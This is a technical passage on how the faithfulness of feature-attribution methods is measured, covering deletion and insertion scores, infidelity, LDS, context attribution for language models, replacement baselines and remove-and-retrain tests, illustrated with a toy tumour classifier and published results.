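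Papers calculate the area in slightly different ways. The means for the tumour classifier include the output for the intact scan, as Samek and colleagues' formula does. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) starts with the output after the first removal, which would change A's deletion score from 0.42 to 0.325 and B's from 0.28 to 0.15. The ranking stays the same here, but comparing scores from different papers could easily be misleading.

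Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the scores together with an attribution method called RISE. RISE masks a picture at random thousands of times and rates each pixel by the model's average output when that pixel is visible. They compared RISE with three other methods on ImageNet photographs, using the network ResNet-50.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
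| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding a square mask over the picture | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE scored best on both measures. It had an advantage because it darkens pixels and records the output, which is almost what the deletion test does. This may be fair, since a method that directly measures what happens when pixels go dark should do well if that is what the user wants to know.

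The two scores also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) compared RISE with its own method and found that RISE's more spread-out maps did better on insertion, while its own sharper maps did better on deletion. The paper recommends deletion because the picture stays close to the original for the first few removals, whereas insertion starts from a picture that the model would not normally see.

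Because both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, researchers can train a program to produce whatever order scores best. Schinagl and colleagues did this for an image classifier and tested their program on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, averaging over three replacement values. It scored 0.138 on deletion and 0.611 on insertion, compared with 0.142 and 0.638 for the best of the eight competing methods. After three further rounds of optimisation on each test photograph, the program's scores improved to about 0.12 and 0.65.

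When a method has been optimised for a test, a good result on that test is weaker evidence that its attributions are faithful. The output can fall quickly either because the method found the inputs that the model relied on or because it found the alterations that disturb the model most. Schinagl and colleagues warn that a method trained to rank single pixels could exploit weaknesses of the particular network, so they ranked larger regions during training and also checked their maps on other measures.

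The tests can also be used on models other than classifiers. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) measured how far a network's grocery sales forecasts moved as inputs were removed. Across 30 products in particular stores, the gap between the attribution's order and a random order averaged 0.217 on deletion and 0.271 on insertion. Both gaps were statistically significant, but their standard deviations, 0.24 and 0.44, were larger than the averages. The attributions for some products may therefore have been no better than a random order, so a manager can't assume that the average applies to a particular forecast.

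### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A long curve isn't always necessary. A user who reads only the few highest-scoring words may just want to know whether the model needed those words and whether they were enough for its prediction. DeYoung and colleagues' two removal tests for text correspond to these questions. Let R be the set of the k highest-scoring words, and let f be the model's probability for the class it predicted from the full text x. In the notation of Shanklin and colleagues,

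comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R),

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone).

High comprehensiveness is good, because removing the important words should lower the probability. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a low score means the selected words were sufficient.

With k = 1, attribution A selects the first lesion patch. Removing it doesn't change the output, so A's comprehensiveness is 0. Keeping only that patch gives an output of 0.3, so A's sufficiency is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Attribution B selects the timestamp. Removing it lowers the output to 0.3, and keeping only the timestamp gives 0.5, so B does better on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of 0.5 and a sufficiency of 0.3.

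The choice of k can change the scores considerably. With k = 2, attribution A selects both patches, and its comprehensiveness rises from 0 to 0.3. B selects the timestamp and one patch, which together produce the full output of 0.8, so its sufficiency improves to 0. An evaluator who reports only k = 1 would miss that A's second-ranked patch was useful. Reporting several values of k avoids this but requires a few more runs of the model.

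### Checking the sizes of the scores

If we multiplied all of B's scores by ten, B would assign the timestamp a contribution of 5 to an output of 0.8. The order of its scores and its results on every test so far would stay the same.

Infidelity, a measure from Yeh and colleagues, does take the sizes into account. The evaluator chooses a range of ways to alter the input. For each one, the attribution implies a certain change in the output, and the score is the average squared difference between that change and the real one. As Shanklin and colleagues write it,

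infidelity = average over I of [Σᵢ aᵢIᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²,

where aᵢ is the attribution score of input i and Iᵢ is the amount subtracted from that input. In the tumour example, Iᵢ is 1 for a removed input and 0 for the others, so the sum is simply the total score of the removed inputs. Lower is better.

The formula fits attributions, such as gradients, that give the effect per unit of change in an input. Shapley values give an input's whole contribution, so an evaluator should first code each input as present or removed, as in the tumour example. Otherwise the formula would multiply a pixel's contribution by the pixel's brightness, which the contribution already reflects.

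Suppose that the evaluator chooses three removals.

| Removed | Actual fall | Fall implied by A | Fall implied by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp (x₁) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| First patch (x₂) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Both patches (x₂ and x₃) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.16 | 0.0075 |

A is wrong by 0.4 every time. B is right about the timestamp and about the lesion as a whole, but it overstates the effect of removing the first patch alone.

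The linear datamodeling score (LDS) also adds up the scores of several inputs, but it checks only whether the totals put the altered inputs in the right order. Park and colleagues introduced it, and Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use it for language models. The evaluator draws many random removals, typically dropping each input with probability 1/2. For each removal j, let vᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ be 1 if input i remains and 0 if it is gone. The evaluator runs the model on the remaining inputs, adds up their attribution scores, and finally computes Spearman's rank correlation ρ between the two lists:

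LDS = ρ(outputs f(v⁽ʲ⁾), totals Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ⁽ʲ⁾), over all removals j.

A score of 1 means that whenever one altered input has a higher total than another, it also has a higher output. Over all 16 combinations of the tumour classifier's inputs, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.96.

The LDS uses ranks, so doubling every score in B would leave its LDS at 0.96 but raise its infidelity from 0.0075 to about 0.14. The LDS therefore suits attributions whose scores have no natural unit, such as attention weights. Infidelity is the better choice if someone will read the scores as amounts, for instance to report that the timestamp added 0.5 to the tumour score.

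### Inputs that stand in for each other

B is faithful but doesn't score perfectly on either infidelity or the LDS, because the two lesion patches, x₂ and x₃, are redundant. Either one is enough to add 0.3 to the output, so removing only one leaves the output at 0.8, while removing both lowers it to 0.5. Someone who removes inputs one at a time would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the lesion.

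No list of four scores can predict all of these results. Each of the two patches would need a score of 0 to match the result of removing it alone, but their scores would have to add up to 0.3 to match the result of removing both. Some of the error therefore comes from summarising the classifier as a list of separate scores, so an infidelity above 0 doesn't prove that a better attribution exists.

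Real inputs are often redundant, since neighbouring pixels resemble each other and a document may state the same fact several times. Testing every combination is rarely possible, because even 100 sentences form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A practical compromise is to remove sentences at random. If each sentence is removed independently with probability 1/2, any two sentences are removed together in a quarter of the trials on average. But five sentences that state the same fact are all removed together in only one trial in 32, so a small sample could easily miss their joint effect.

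Better ways of removing a single input don't solve this problem. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score each token of a prompt without deleting it. They compare the probability of the model's response given the full prompt with its average probability over all possible replacements for that token, weighting each replacement by the probability the model assigns it in that position. But if a prompt mentions a date twice, replacing one mention leaves the other in the prompt, and the model will probably assign the original date the highest probability as a replacement. Both mentions could therefore get scores near zero even if the response depends on the date.

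Methods that handle redundancy badly can still do well on some removal tests. Kechyn computes the contributions of groups of inputs by replacing all the inputs, then restoring the groups in a fixed order and crediting each with the change in output it causes. Restoring the tumour classifier's inputs in order from x₁ to x₄ gives a third attribution, C = (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0). Its scores add up to 0.8, as they should, but it gives the second patch a score of 0 only because the first patch was restored earlier.

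| Measure | Better | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | lower | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Insertion | higher | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Comprehensiveness, k = 1 | higher | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sufficiency, k = 1 | lower | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Infidelity, three removals | lower | 0.16 | 0.0075 | 0.03 |
| LDS, all combinations | higher | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The first four measures can't distinguish B from C because both attributions rank the inputs in the same order when we break ties by position. Schinagl and colleagues point out that deletion and insertion depend only on the ranking. C gives both the second patch and the background a score of 0, and if we removed the background first, C's deletion score would worsen from 0.28 to 0.34. The order of tied inputs can therefore change the score, and a program that breaks ties by position sets that order without notifying the user.

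Infidelity separates B from C because C implies that removing the first patch will lower the output by 0.3, when removing it changes nothing. But this result depends on which removals the evaluator chose. If the test had removed x₃ alone instead of x₂ alone, C would have scored a perfect 0 and B would still have scored 0.0075. Over all 16 combinations, C's error is twice B's. An evaluator who can't try every combination should at least choose the removals at random, because a hand-picked set can favour either attribution.

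### Scoring the passages a language model used

Language models often answer questions from documents supplied with the prompt. Context attribution scores the parts of those documents, usually sentences or tokens, by their influence on the response. Users can treat the highest-scoring sentences as citations and check the response against them. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model is given a report of an American football match and answers that a player's shortest field goal was 21 yards. A useful attribution points to the place in the report where the model got that number.

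Nobody has marked the sentences that the model used, so researchers rely on removal. They keep the response fixed and ask how likely the model is to produce it without certain parts of the context:

top-k drop = log p(response | full context) − log p(response | context without the k highest-scoring parts).

This is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale. With natural logarithms, a drop of 2.3 means the response has become ten times less likely. The logarithm is convenient because a long response has a tiny probability even when the model gives every word a high probability.

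Cohen-Wang and colleagues wanted attributions that took less computation than removing sentences for every new response. A language model contains many attention heads, components that each assign their own weights to the preceding tokens. Some heads are much more informative than others, so the researchers learned how much to rely on each one. They removed random parts of each of 2,000 training examples 32 times and fitted the reliance on each head to predict the model's output. This took about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times, but they had to do it only once for each model.

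They tested the method on 400 examples from each of several datasets, including news summaries and questions that require information from more than one document. They scored sentences and tokens of the supplied context for two models. For a third, which writes out intermediate reasoning before answering, they also scored parts of that reasoning. The learned combination consistently beat gradients and a plain average of all the heads on both the top-5 drop and the LDS. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many removals for each response.

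The comparison shows that the method can predict the effects of removals with little compute. It is weaker as independent evidence of faithfulness, because the researchers used removals both to train the method and to judge it. They defend this by defining a part of the context as influential if removing it would substantially affect what the model generates. In a more practical test on questions from the HotpotQA dataset, they kept only the highest-scoring passages and asked the model again, and its answers improved. This suggests that the scores can identify useful passages, though better answers don't prove that the scores describe how the model produced its original answer.

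Researchers use similar tests on changes inside a model. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's reasoning is affected when the prompt suggests that a story's author was in the wrong. They trained a small module to edit the model's internal state at each token so that the model behaved as if the suggestion had been added or taken away. They scored the edits with Integrated Gradients. For each response, they then switched off the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones, one at a time. The median rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.58 in one model and 0.68 in another.

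Ranking the edits by size, with no attribution at all, gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53, so the attributions added information, but less than one would infer from the 0.68 alone. Mixing the highest-scoring edits with random ones probably also raised the attributions' correlations, since it is easier to separate large effects from negligible ones than to rank several large effects correctly.

### When the model already knows the answer

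An evaluator can discover that the two lesion patches are redundant by removing both. This isn't possible if the model has memorised the information in a passage. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a question about an older version of a programming library. The documentation in the prompt correctly states that a certain command works in that version, but the model may have learned this in training. If so, removing the passage hardly affects the response, and the passage gets a low score even though it supports the answer.

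Trinh and colleagues controlled what three language models knew by fine-tuning them on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They paired each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions with six passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts they had left out. They then applied four attribution methods to both the original and the fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuning changed the rankings a lot. The agreement between a method's rankings before and after was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top ranks. Two random orders of six passages would average about 0.3 on this scale, so the lowest results are close to chance. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the methods rather than an effect of the new knowledge. But three of the methods compute their scores from the probability of the response, and those scores generally fell after fine-tuning, as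 expected if the models now depended less on the passages.

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could be used to identify the passages the model had learned from. They considered only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any context and the original model couldn't. Guessing would classify half of the passages correctly, and the best method reached 52%. None of the methods was designed for this task, so they had to add a rule that turned scores into labels. But a poor rule can't fully explain the failure, because the scores separated the two groups of passages no better than chance at any threshold.

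Trinh and colleagues conclude that the attributions are unfaithful when the model already has the knowledge. Whether this is right depends on what a score is supposed to mean. They want a passage that supports the answer to keep its score whether or not the model has memorised its contents. But if a score should describe how the model's output depends on the supplied text, the score should fall after fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model is a different model that no longer needs the passage. A user who wants to know what the response depended on can accept the low score, but it might lead someone looking for citations to discard a passage that supports the answer.

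Removal tests can't reveal the problem, because they miss what the attributions miss. Trinh and colleagues add that these tests favour attribution methods that resemble them. ContextCite fits a linear model to the outputs after random removals, which is very close to what the LDS measures, and it had the highest LDS in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets in their main comparison. AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing one passage at a time, which the top-1 drop measures, and it had the largest top-1 drop in six of the nine. This could be because the tests favour them, but the results would look much the same if the two methods were simply good. TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal representations instead, had an LDS between 0.11 and 0.56.

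Trinh and colleagues measure correct answers instead of probabilities. They compare the original model's accuracy with no context, with all six passages, with only the top-ranked passages, and with those passages removed. For the largest of the three models, the three passages ranked highest by a method called TracLLM were enough to recover the whole gain in accuracy from the context. Removing those three lost only 44% of the gain, because the other passages often supplied the same information, just as the two lesion patches did. The measure requires the correct answers, though still not marked relevant passages, and it can't explain a wrong answer.

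An evaluator can check whether memorised knowledge could be affecting a removal test by also removing the entire context. If the response remains about as likely without any documents, the model didn't need them to produce it, and removing individual passages can't show which ones support the answer.

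## Choosing replacement values and deciding whether to retrain

Removal tests don't require a list of relevant inputs, but the evaluator still has to choose what replaces a removed input, and that choice can decide which attribution scores best. In the tumour example, the evaluator removed an input by setting it to 0. Suppose instead that inputs can take any value from 0 to 1 and the evaluator removes them by blurring. Blurring destroys the lesion's fine texture, so both patches fall to 0, but the timestamp is in large print and falls only to 0.8.

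| Inputs blurred | Output, A's order (x₂, x₃, x₁, x₄) | Output, B's order (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.58 | 0.60 |

A lower mean is better, so attribution A now narrowly beats B. With zeros as the replacement values, B won easily, 0.28 to 0.42. The classifier and the attributions are the same in both tests. The blurred test correctly shows that blurring the timestamp lowers the output by only 0.1, but a developer who wants to know whether the classifier uses the timestamp needs a replacement that removes it.

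### Rankings that change with the replacement

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much the choice of replacement matters for real networks. They ran ResNet-50 on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods with different replacements. Across their experiments they tried 11 kinds, including zeros, the average colour, random noise, local averages, shuffled pixels and filtered versions of the picture. The ranking of the methods changed so much that an evaluator could favour a particular method by choosing a suitable replacement. Rankings were similarly unstable for a vision transformer, which has a different design.

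They also prove that even linear models have this problem. Suppose f = 3u + v, with u = 1 and v = 4. Setting u to 0 lowers the output by 3, and setting v to 0 lowers it by 4, so the best ranking puts v first. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives this ranking. If the evaluator instead subtracts 1 from each removed input, u lowers the output by 3 and v by only 1, so the best ranking puts u first, as the plain gradient does. Both methods correctly describe the model's response, but to different changes.

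Insertion gave more stable rankings than deletion, but Picard and colleagues distrust this stability. They measured how far the network's internal representation of each altered picture was from that of the nearest training picture. About 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from pictures closer to it. Since insertion starts with only replacement values, it may mostly reward maps that quickly make the picture recognisable again. Blücher and colleagues had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, but in a test with ten replacements and 12 attribution methods, the resulting ranking still depended on the replacement.

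A good replacement should remove the evidence and leave a picture similar to those the network was trained on. Picard and colleagues found that the usual replacements achieve one aim at the expense of the other. Many aren't even neutral. For most of them, the network still confidently predicted a class when the replacement covered the whole picture. Filling the gap with a generative model looks more natural but can put the evidence back. If a classifier recognises a husky by the surrounding snow and that snow is removed, the generative model fills the gap with more snow.

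To fix this, they generate a separate replacement image for each network. They adjust the image until the values entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that the image gives the network almost no evidence for any class. While adjusting it, they hold its mix of coarse and fine detail at the dataset average. This image removed evidence more efficiently than the other replacements and stayed closer to the training data.

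That is a better compromise on the two measures, but it doesn't show that the test ranks attribution methods correctly. The network's output indicates an empty image only when the input is the whole generated image, and a piece pasted into a photograph of a dog may still look strange. Cai and colleagues are wary of testing an attribution method with a different replacement from the one it used. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline measures change from black, so it may score lower under another replacement simply because the test measures a different change. However, if each method is tested with its own replacement, the methods are no longer compared on the same test.

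### Missing evidence or a strange picture

The out-of-distribution objection applies to any replacement that produces unfamiliar inputs. The output may fall because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data, rather than because the evidence is gone.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, average accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels contained enough evidence to classify most of the photographs, but the original network couldn't use it.

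Much of the original fall in accuracy probably happened because the altered pictures were unfamiliar to the network. The gap between 0.5% and 63.53% doesn't measure this effect exactly, since the new networks may also have learned to use different evidence. The effect might not matter for comparing attributions if every altered picture were equally strange, but a scattered map produces a speckled picture and a smooth map produces a large blank patch. An attribution may therefore score better because its pattern of removal confuses the network more.

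### Remove and retrain

To separate the two causes, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. Make separate copies of the dataset with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on each altered training set, and repeat this five times, because training varies from run to run.
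4. Measure the average accuracy on test pictures altered in the same way. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method.

The evaluator needs the training data and the correct labels, but doesn't need the relevant pixels to be marked. Two controls, a random ranking and an edge detector, show how far accuracy falls when the ranking doesn't depend on the network.

On ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs, removing the pixels ranked highest by three popular methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation) lowered accuracy *less* than removing random pixels did, at every level of removal. These methods did no better than the edge detector, although they had appeared to work without retraining. SmoothGrad also failed to beat random removal. Two of its variants beat random removal by a wide margin: one squares the maps of the noisy copies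 before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

ROAR takes a lot of computing. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets, with five levels and five runs per level, which required training 1,350 networks. Khakzar and colleagues needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and left out ImageNet because it would have taken too much computing.

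### What a new network can learn

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network they test isn't the one they set out to explain. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the removed inputs were uninformative or the remaining inputs carry the same information. Testing several levels of removal should reveal when information is duplicated in this way.

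This argument is weaker when the original model ignored good evidence or relied too much on poor evidence. Suppose that, in the hospital's data, a new classifier can reach 95% accuracy from either lesion patch and 90% from the timestamp alone, and that each attribution ranks the inputs the same way for every scan. A ranks the two patches highest, so removing its top two inputs leaves only the timestamp as useful evidence, and accuracy is 90%. B ranks the timestamp and one patch highest, so the other patch remains after removal and accuracy is 95%. ROAR therefore ranks A above B, even though the original classifier gets most of its score from the timestamp.

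Hooker and colleagues' own artificial example has a similar difficulty. All 16 inputs share a source of noise, but only the first four also carry information about the label, so the worst possible ranking puts the other 12 first. When Hooker and colleagues removed inputs in this order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they count as a mistake by the test. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

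But the original model fails without the 12 inputs because they are suppressor variables, which it uses to cancel the shared noise. A new model can instead learn to cancel the noise by comparing the four informative inputs with each other. Retraining therefore shows that the 12 inputs are unnecessary for predicting the label, but not that the original model ignored them.

A new network can also learn from the shape of the removed region. If an attribution marks a lesion exactly, replacing those pixels with grey leaves a lesion-shaped hole. Healthy scans have holes of other shapes, so a new classifier can learn that a lesion-shaped hole means a tumour. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the precise attribution a poor score. Similarly, removing the pixels of a handwritten 7 can leave a hole in the shape of a 7.

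A replacement that blends into its surroundings would make the removed area harder to see. Cai and colleagues report that Rong and colleagues (2022) and Park and colleagues (2023) tried to improve retraining tests by choosing better replacement values. Cai and colleagues object that Park and colleagues' use of generative models gives up precise control over what the test changes. Good replacements may also leave some bias, since *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD, the test that Rong and colleagues developed, favour blurry maps.

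The bias may arise because a network can often guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but can't fill in a large hole. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found direct evidence of the bias on CIFAR-10. Smoothing the maps from its own method, which adds no information about the network, made their ROAR result as good as those of the two leading methods, whose maps were already smooth. The two successful variants in Hooker and colleagues' study also tended to remove whole objects, so part of their advantage may have come from the shape of their maps.

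### Inputs with negative scores

Cai and colleagues give another reason why well-regarded methods do worse than random removal. An input has a negative score when it lowers the output for the class in question, usually because it is evidence for a different class. ROAR removes the inputs with the highest scores first, so those with strongly negative scores remain.

Suppose a collection has 100 photographs in each of ten classes, and snow appears in 80 wolf photographs, 20 husky photographs and no others. Snow is evidence for "wolf", so it gets a positive score in the wolf photographs and probably a negative one in the husky photographs. ROAR erases the snow from the wolf photographs and leaves it in the husky photographs. This raises the chance that a snowy photograph shows a husky from 20% to 100%, and a new network can learn that snow means "husky".

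Cai and colleagues give a proof that removing such a feature makes it more informative about the class in which it survives. The proof relies on an approximation that works only when the removal affects few pictures. Suppose there are three classes of 100 photographs, with snow in every wolf photograph and five husky photographs. Removing the snow from the wolf photographs lowers the mutual information between snow and "husky" (how much knowing one reveals about the other) from about 0.17 to 0.03 bits. Removal does leak information about the class, but how much depends on the data.

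Even parts of the animal itself can have negative attribution scores. Most classifiers compute a raw score for each class and convert these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the only classes are "husky" and "wolf", and a patch of fur raises the raw score for "husky" by 1 and for "wolf" by 2. The probability of "husky" then falls, so a faithful attribution of this probability should give the fur a negative score, although the fur supports "husky".

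Hooker and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. Squaring an attribution makes all its scores positive, so inputs with strongly negative scores move to the top of the ranking. Squaring alone moved the three basic methods from below random removal to slightly above it. But averaging squared maps of noisy copies produced a much larger gain, so negative scores can't account for all of the differences.

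### Keeping the top-ranked inputs

One solution is to rank inputs by the size of their scores and ignore the sign. Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test by keeping the highest-scoring inputs, replacing all the others and training a new network, so that higher accuracy indicates a better attribution. They argue that ROAR requires an attribution to find every input relevant to the task, including those the model never used. Keep-and-retrain only tests whether the top-ranked inputs are useful.

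Hooker and colleagues had tried keep-and-retrain and dismissed it because all the methods scored within a narrow range. Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR appeared to separate methods better only because the comparison mixed signed attributions, which suffer from the leak, with squared ones, which don't. This explains why ROAR's range was wide, but not why keep-and-retrain's was narrow. Cai and colleagues did their full retraining on datasets smaller than ImageNet, so their results don't settle whether keep-and-retrain can separate methods at ImageNet's scale.

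To reduce computation, Cai and colleagues start from the network they want to explain and train it a little further on the altered pictures. The version that needs the least computation changes only the classification head, the last layer, which combines the features found by earlier layers into class scores. It uses 10% of the data for 10% of the training epochs (passes through the data), which means processing a hundredth as many pictures, so they report a speedup of 100 times over full retraining. In their small experiments, the head trained for ten epochs on 10% of the data, while full training took 30, 80 or 300 epochs, so by the same count the speedup was about 30, 80 or 300 times.

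The table gives accuracy in per cent when only 10% of the pixels remain. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and STL10 contain small photographs of objects.

| Dataset | Test | Better | Random | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ROAR | lower | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST | Keep and retrain | higher | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
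| MNIST | Keep, train head only | higher | 32.9 | 59.2 | 74.2 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ROAR | lower | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Keep and retrain | higher | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Keep, train head only | higher | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |
| STL10 | ROAR | lower | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL10 | Keep and retrain | higher | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
| STL10 | Keep, train head only | higher | 15.3 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 36.3 |

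Under ROAR, all three methods do worse than random removal, as in Hooker and colleagues' study. When the test keeps the top-ranked pixels, Integrated Gradients comes first on every dataset, followed by SmoothGrad and then plain gradients. On CIFAR-10 with full retraining, however, Integrated Gradients leads SmoothGrad by less than the variation between runs.

Cai and colleagues also suggest comparing the results of the two tests. Keeping the top-ranked tenth of the pixels should give higher accuracy than keeping the bottom-ranked tenth, which is what remains after ROAR removes the top-ranked 90%. Integrated Gradients passes this check on all three datasets. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad fail it on CIFAR-10 and STL10, which is evidence against both methods whichever test one prefers.

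On ImageNet, they trained only the head. They measured accuracy after keeping the top-ranked pixels and after removing the pixels with the largest scores of either sign. They then averaged the gap between the two over different levels of removal and counted a larger gap as better. Smoothed Integrated Gradients, which adds noise along the path, had the largest gap, about 30 points on both ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin. Ordinary Integrated Gradients had a gap of 21.5 points on ResNet-50 but only 3.3 on Swin, where its ranking was barely distinguishable from a random one.

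The inputs' contributions may cancel along the path that Integrated Gradients follows. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², the output and its gradient stay at 0 along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both inputs get a score of 0. Adding noise moves points off this line and can reveal that both inputs matter.

### What the reply leaves open

Cai and colleagues support their tests partly by noting that the rankings agree with theory, which leads them to expect Integrated Gradients to rank first. That result therefore can't also be strong evidence for the method. They also treat unexpected results inconsistently, blaming the test when Integrated Gradients did badly under ROAR but the method when it did badly on Swin. They do show Swin maps with high scores on areas that look uninformative, but they judged this by eye, and a transformer might use those areas.

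Negative scores don't seem to explain everything in their data either. On CIFAR-10, they removed the 90% of pixels with the largest absolute scores and trained only the head. Accuracy was between 19.7% and 20.3% for all three methods and 19.1% for random removal, so none of the methods lowered accuracy more than random removal did. Perhaps too few pixels remained for any ranking to do better.

The shape of the region can still reveal the class when pixels are kept rather than removed, but the effect on the score is reversed. If the kept pixels trace the outline of a 7, a new network can recognise the 7 from the outline, and the attribution gets a higher score than the pixel values justify.

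Training only the head keeps the test closer to the original model, but the test still measures accuracy against the correct labels. Suppose the tumour classifier is a network whose earlier layers compute x₁ and max(x₂, x₃), and whose head gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Training the head replaces those weights. If the evaluator keeps one input, A chooses a lesion patch and gets 95% accuracy, while B chooses the timestamp and gets 90%, so A scores higher again. The test shows which features are useful to the new head, but not how much the original head relied on each.

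### Controlling how much text remains

The out-of-distribution problem also affects language models, because deleting words can leave a broken sentence. Zhao and Shan proposed a softer form of removal, which converts each word's score to a probability of keeping that word. Their test removes a word by setting its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, to zero. It then measures how much the model's probabilities for the next word change.

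Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this test. Decoder-only models generate text one token at a time from what comes before, and attribution methods for them produce scores with very different averages. A method with higher scores keeps more words, so it can do better simply because the model sees more of the text. On film reviews with a Llama model, the sufficiency version of the test, where higher is better, gave these results:

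| Scores from | Expected number of words kept | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention. Random numbers came second, ahead of every established method, because they kept the most words.

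Their correction raises every score sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that the average keeping probability equals a target π:

(1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π, for a text of m words.

For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 keep 53% of the words on average. With α = ½, they become 0.9 and 0.5, which keep 70% without changing the ranking. The evaluator repeats the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve.

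After this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency for both models in the main comparison, and no method was clearly best. When the test removed the high-scoring words instead, Grad-ELLM had the highest average for both models. But for one of them it averaged only 0.520, compared with 0.499 for random scores, and Integrated Gradients only matched random scores. Huang and Chan also note that the methods generally beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. They can't tell whether this was because the models needed more context or because the methods ranked the most important words in the wrong order.

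The correction equalises the expected *number* of words, but not necessarily the amount of information they carry. Keeping "very little positive" gives a model much more information about a film review than keeping three articles such as "the". Zeroed embeddings can also be unfamiliar to the model, as Huang and Chan concede. The evaluator must also choose whether the model recomputes its attention after the removal or reuses the attention from the intact text. Recomputing includes the model's adjustment to the missing words, while reusing mostly isolates the loss of their content.

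### Attributions trained to pass the test

If deletion and insertion measure faithfulness, then training a program to do well on them should produce faithful attributions. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) did this with a method called Ra-NEM in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, as Schinagl and colleagues had done with their ranking program.

Ra-NEM trains a second network to rank the pixels of a picture while the classifier stays fixed. At each step it keeps a random number of top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, a blur or random noise. It then adjusts the ranking to raise the probability the classifier gives to the class predicted from the intact picture. Because the number of pixels kept varies, the ranking has to work for both small and large numbers.

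Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others. They subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score and averaged the result over four classifiers. Ra-NEM scored 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for Integrated Gradients and 0.294 for plain gradients. It ranked first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 lower than RISE.

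Møller and colleagues give several reasons to think Ra-NEM has learned more than how to pass one test. It is trained with three kinds of replacement, and its maps change when they randomise the classifier's weights. On ResNet-50, replacing an average of 17% of the pixels in Ra-NEM's order changed the predicted class, compared with 24% in RISE's order. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM beat RISE and Integrated Gradients whether the evaluator replaced pixels with noise, zeros or a blur.

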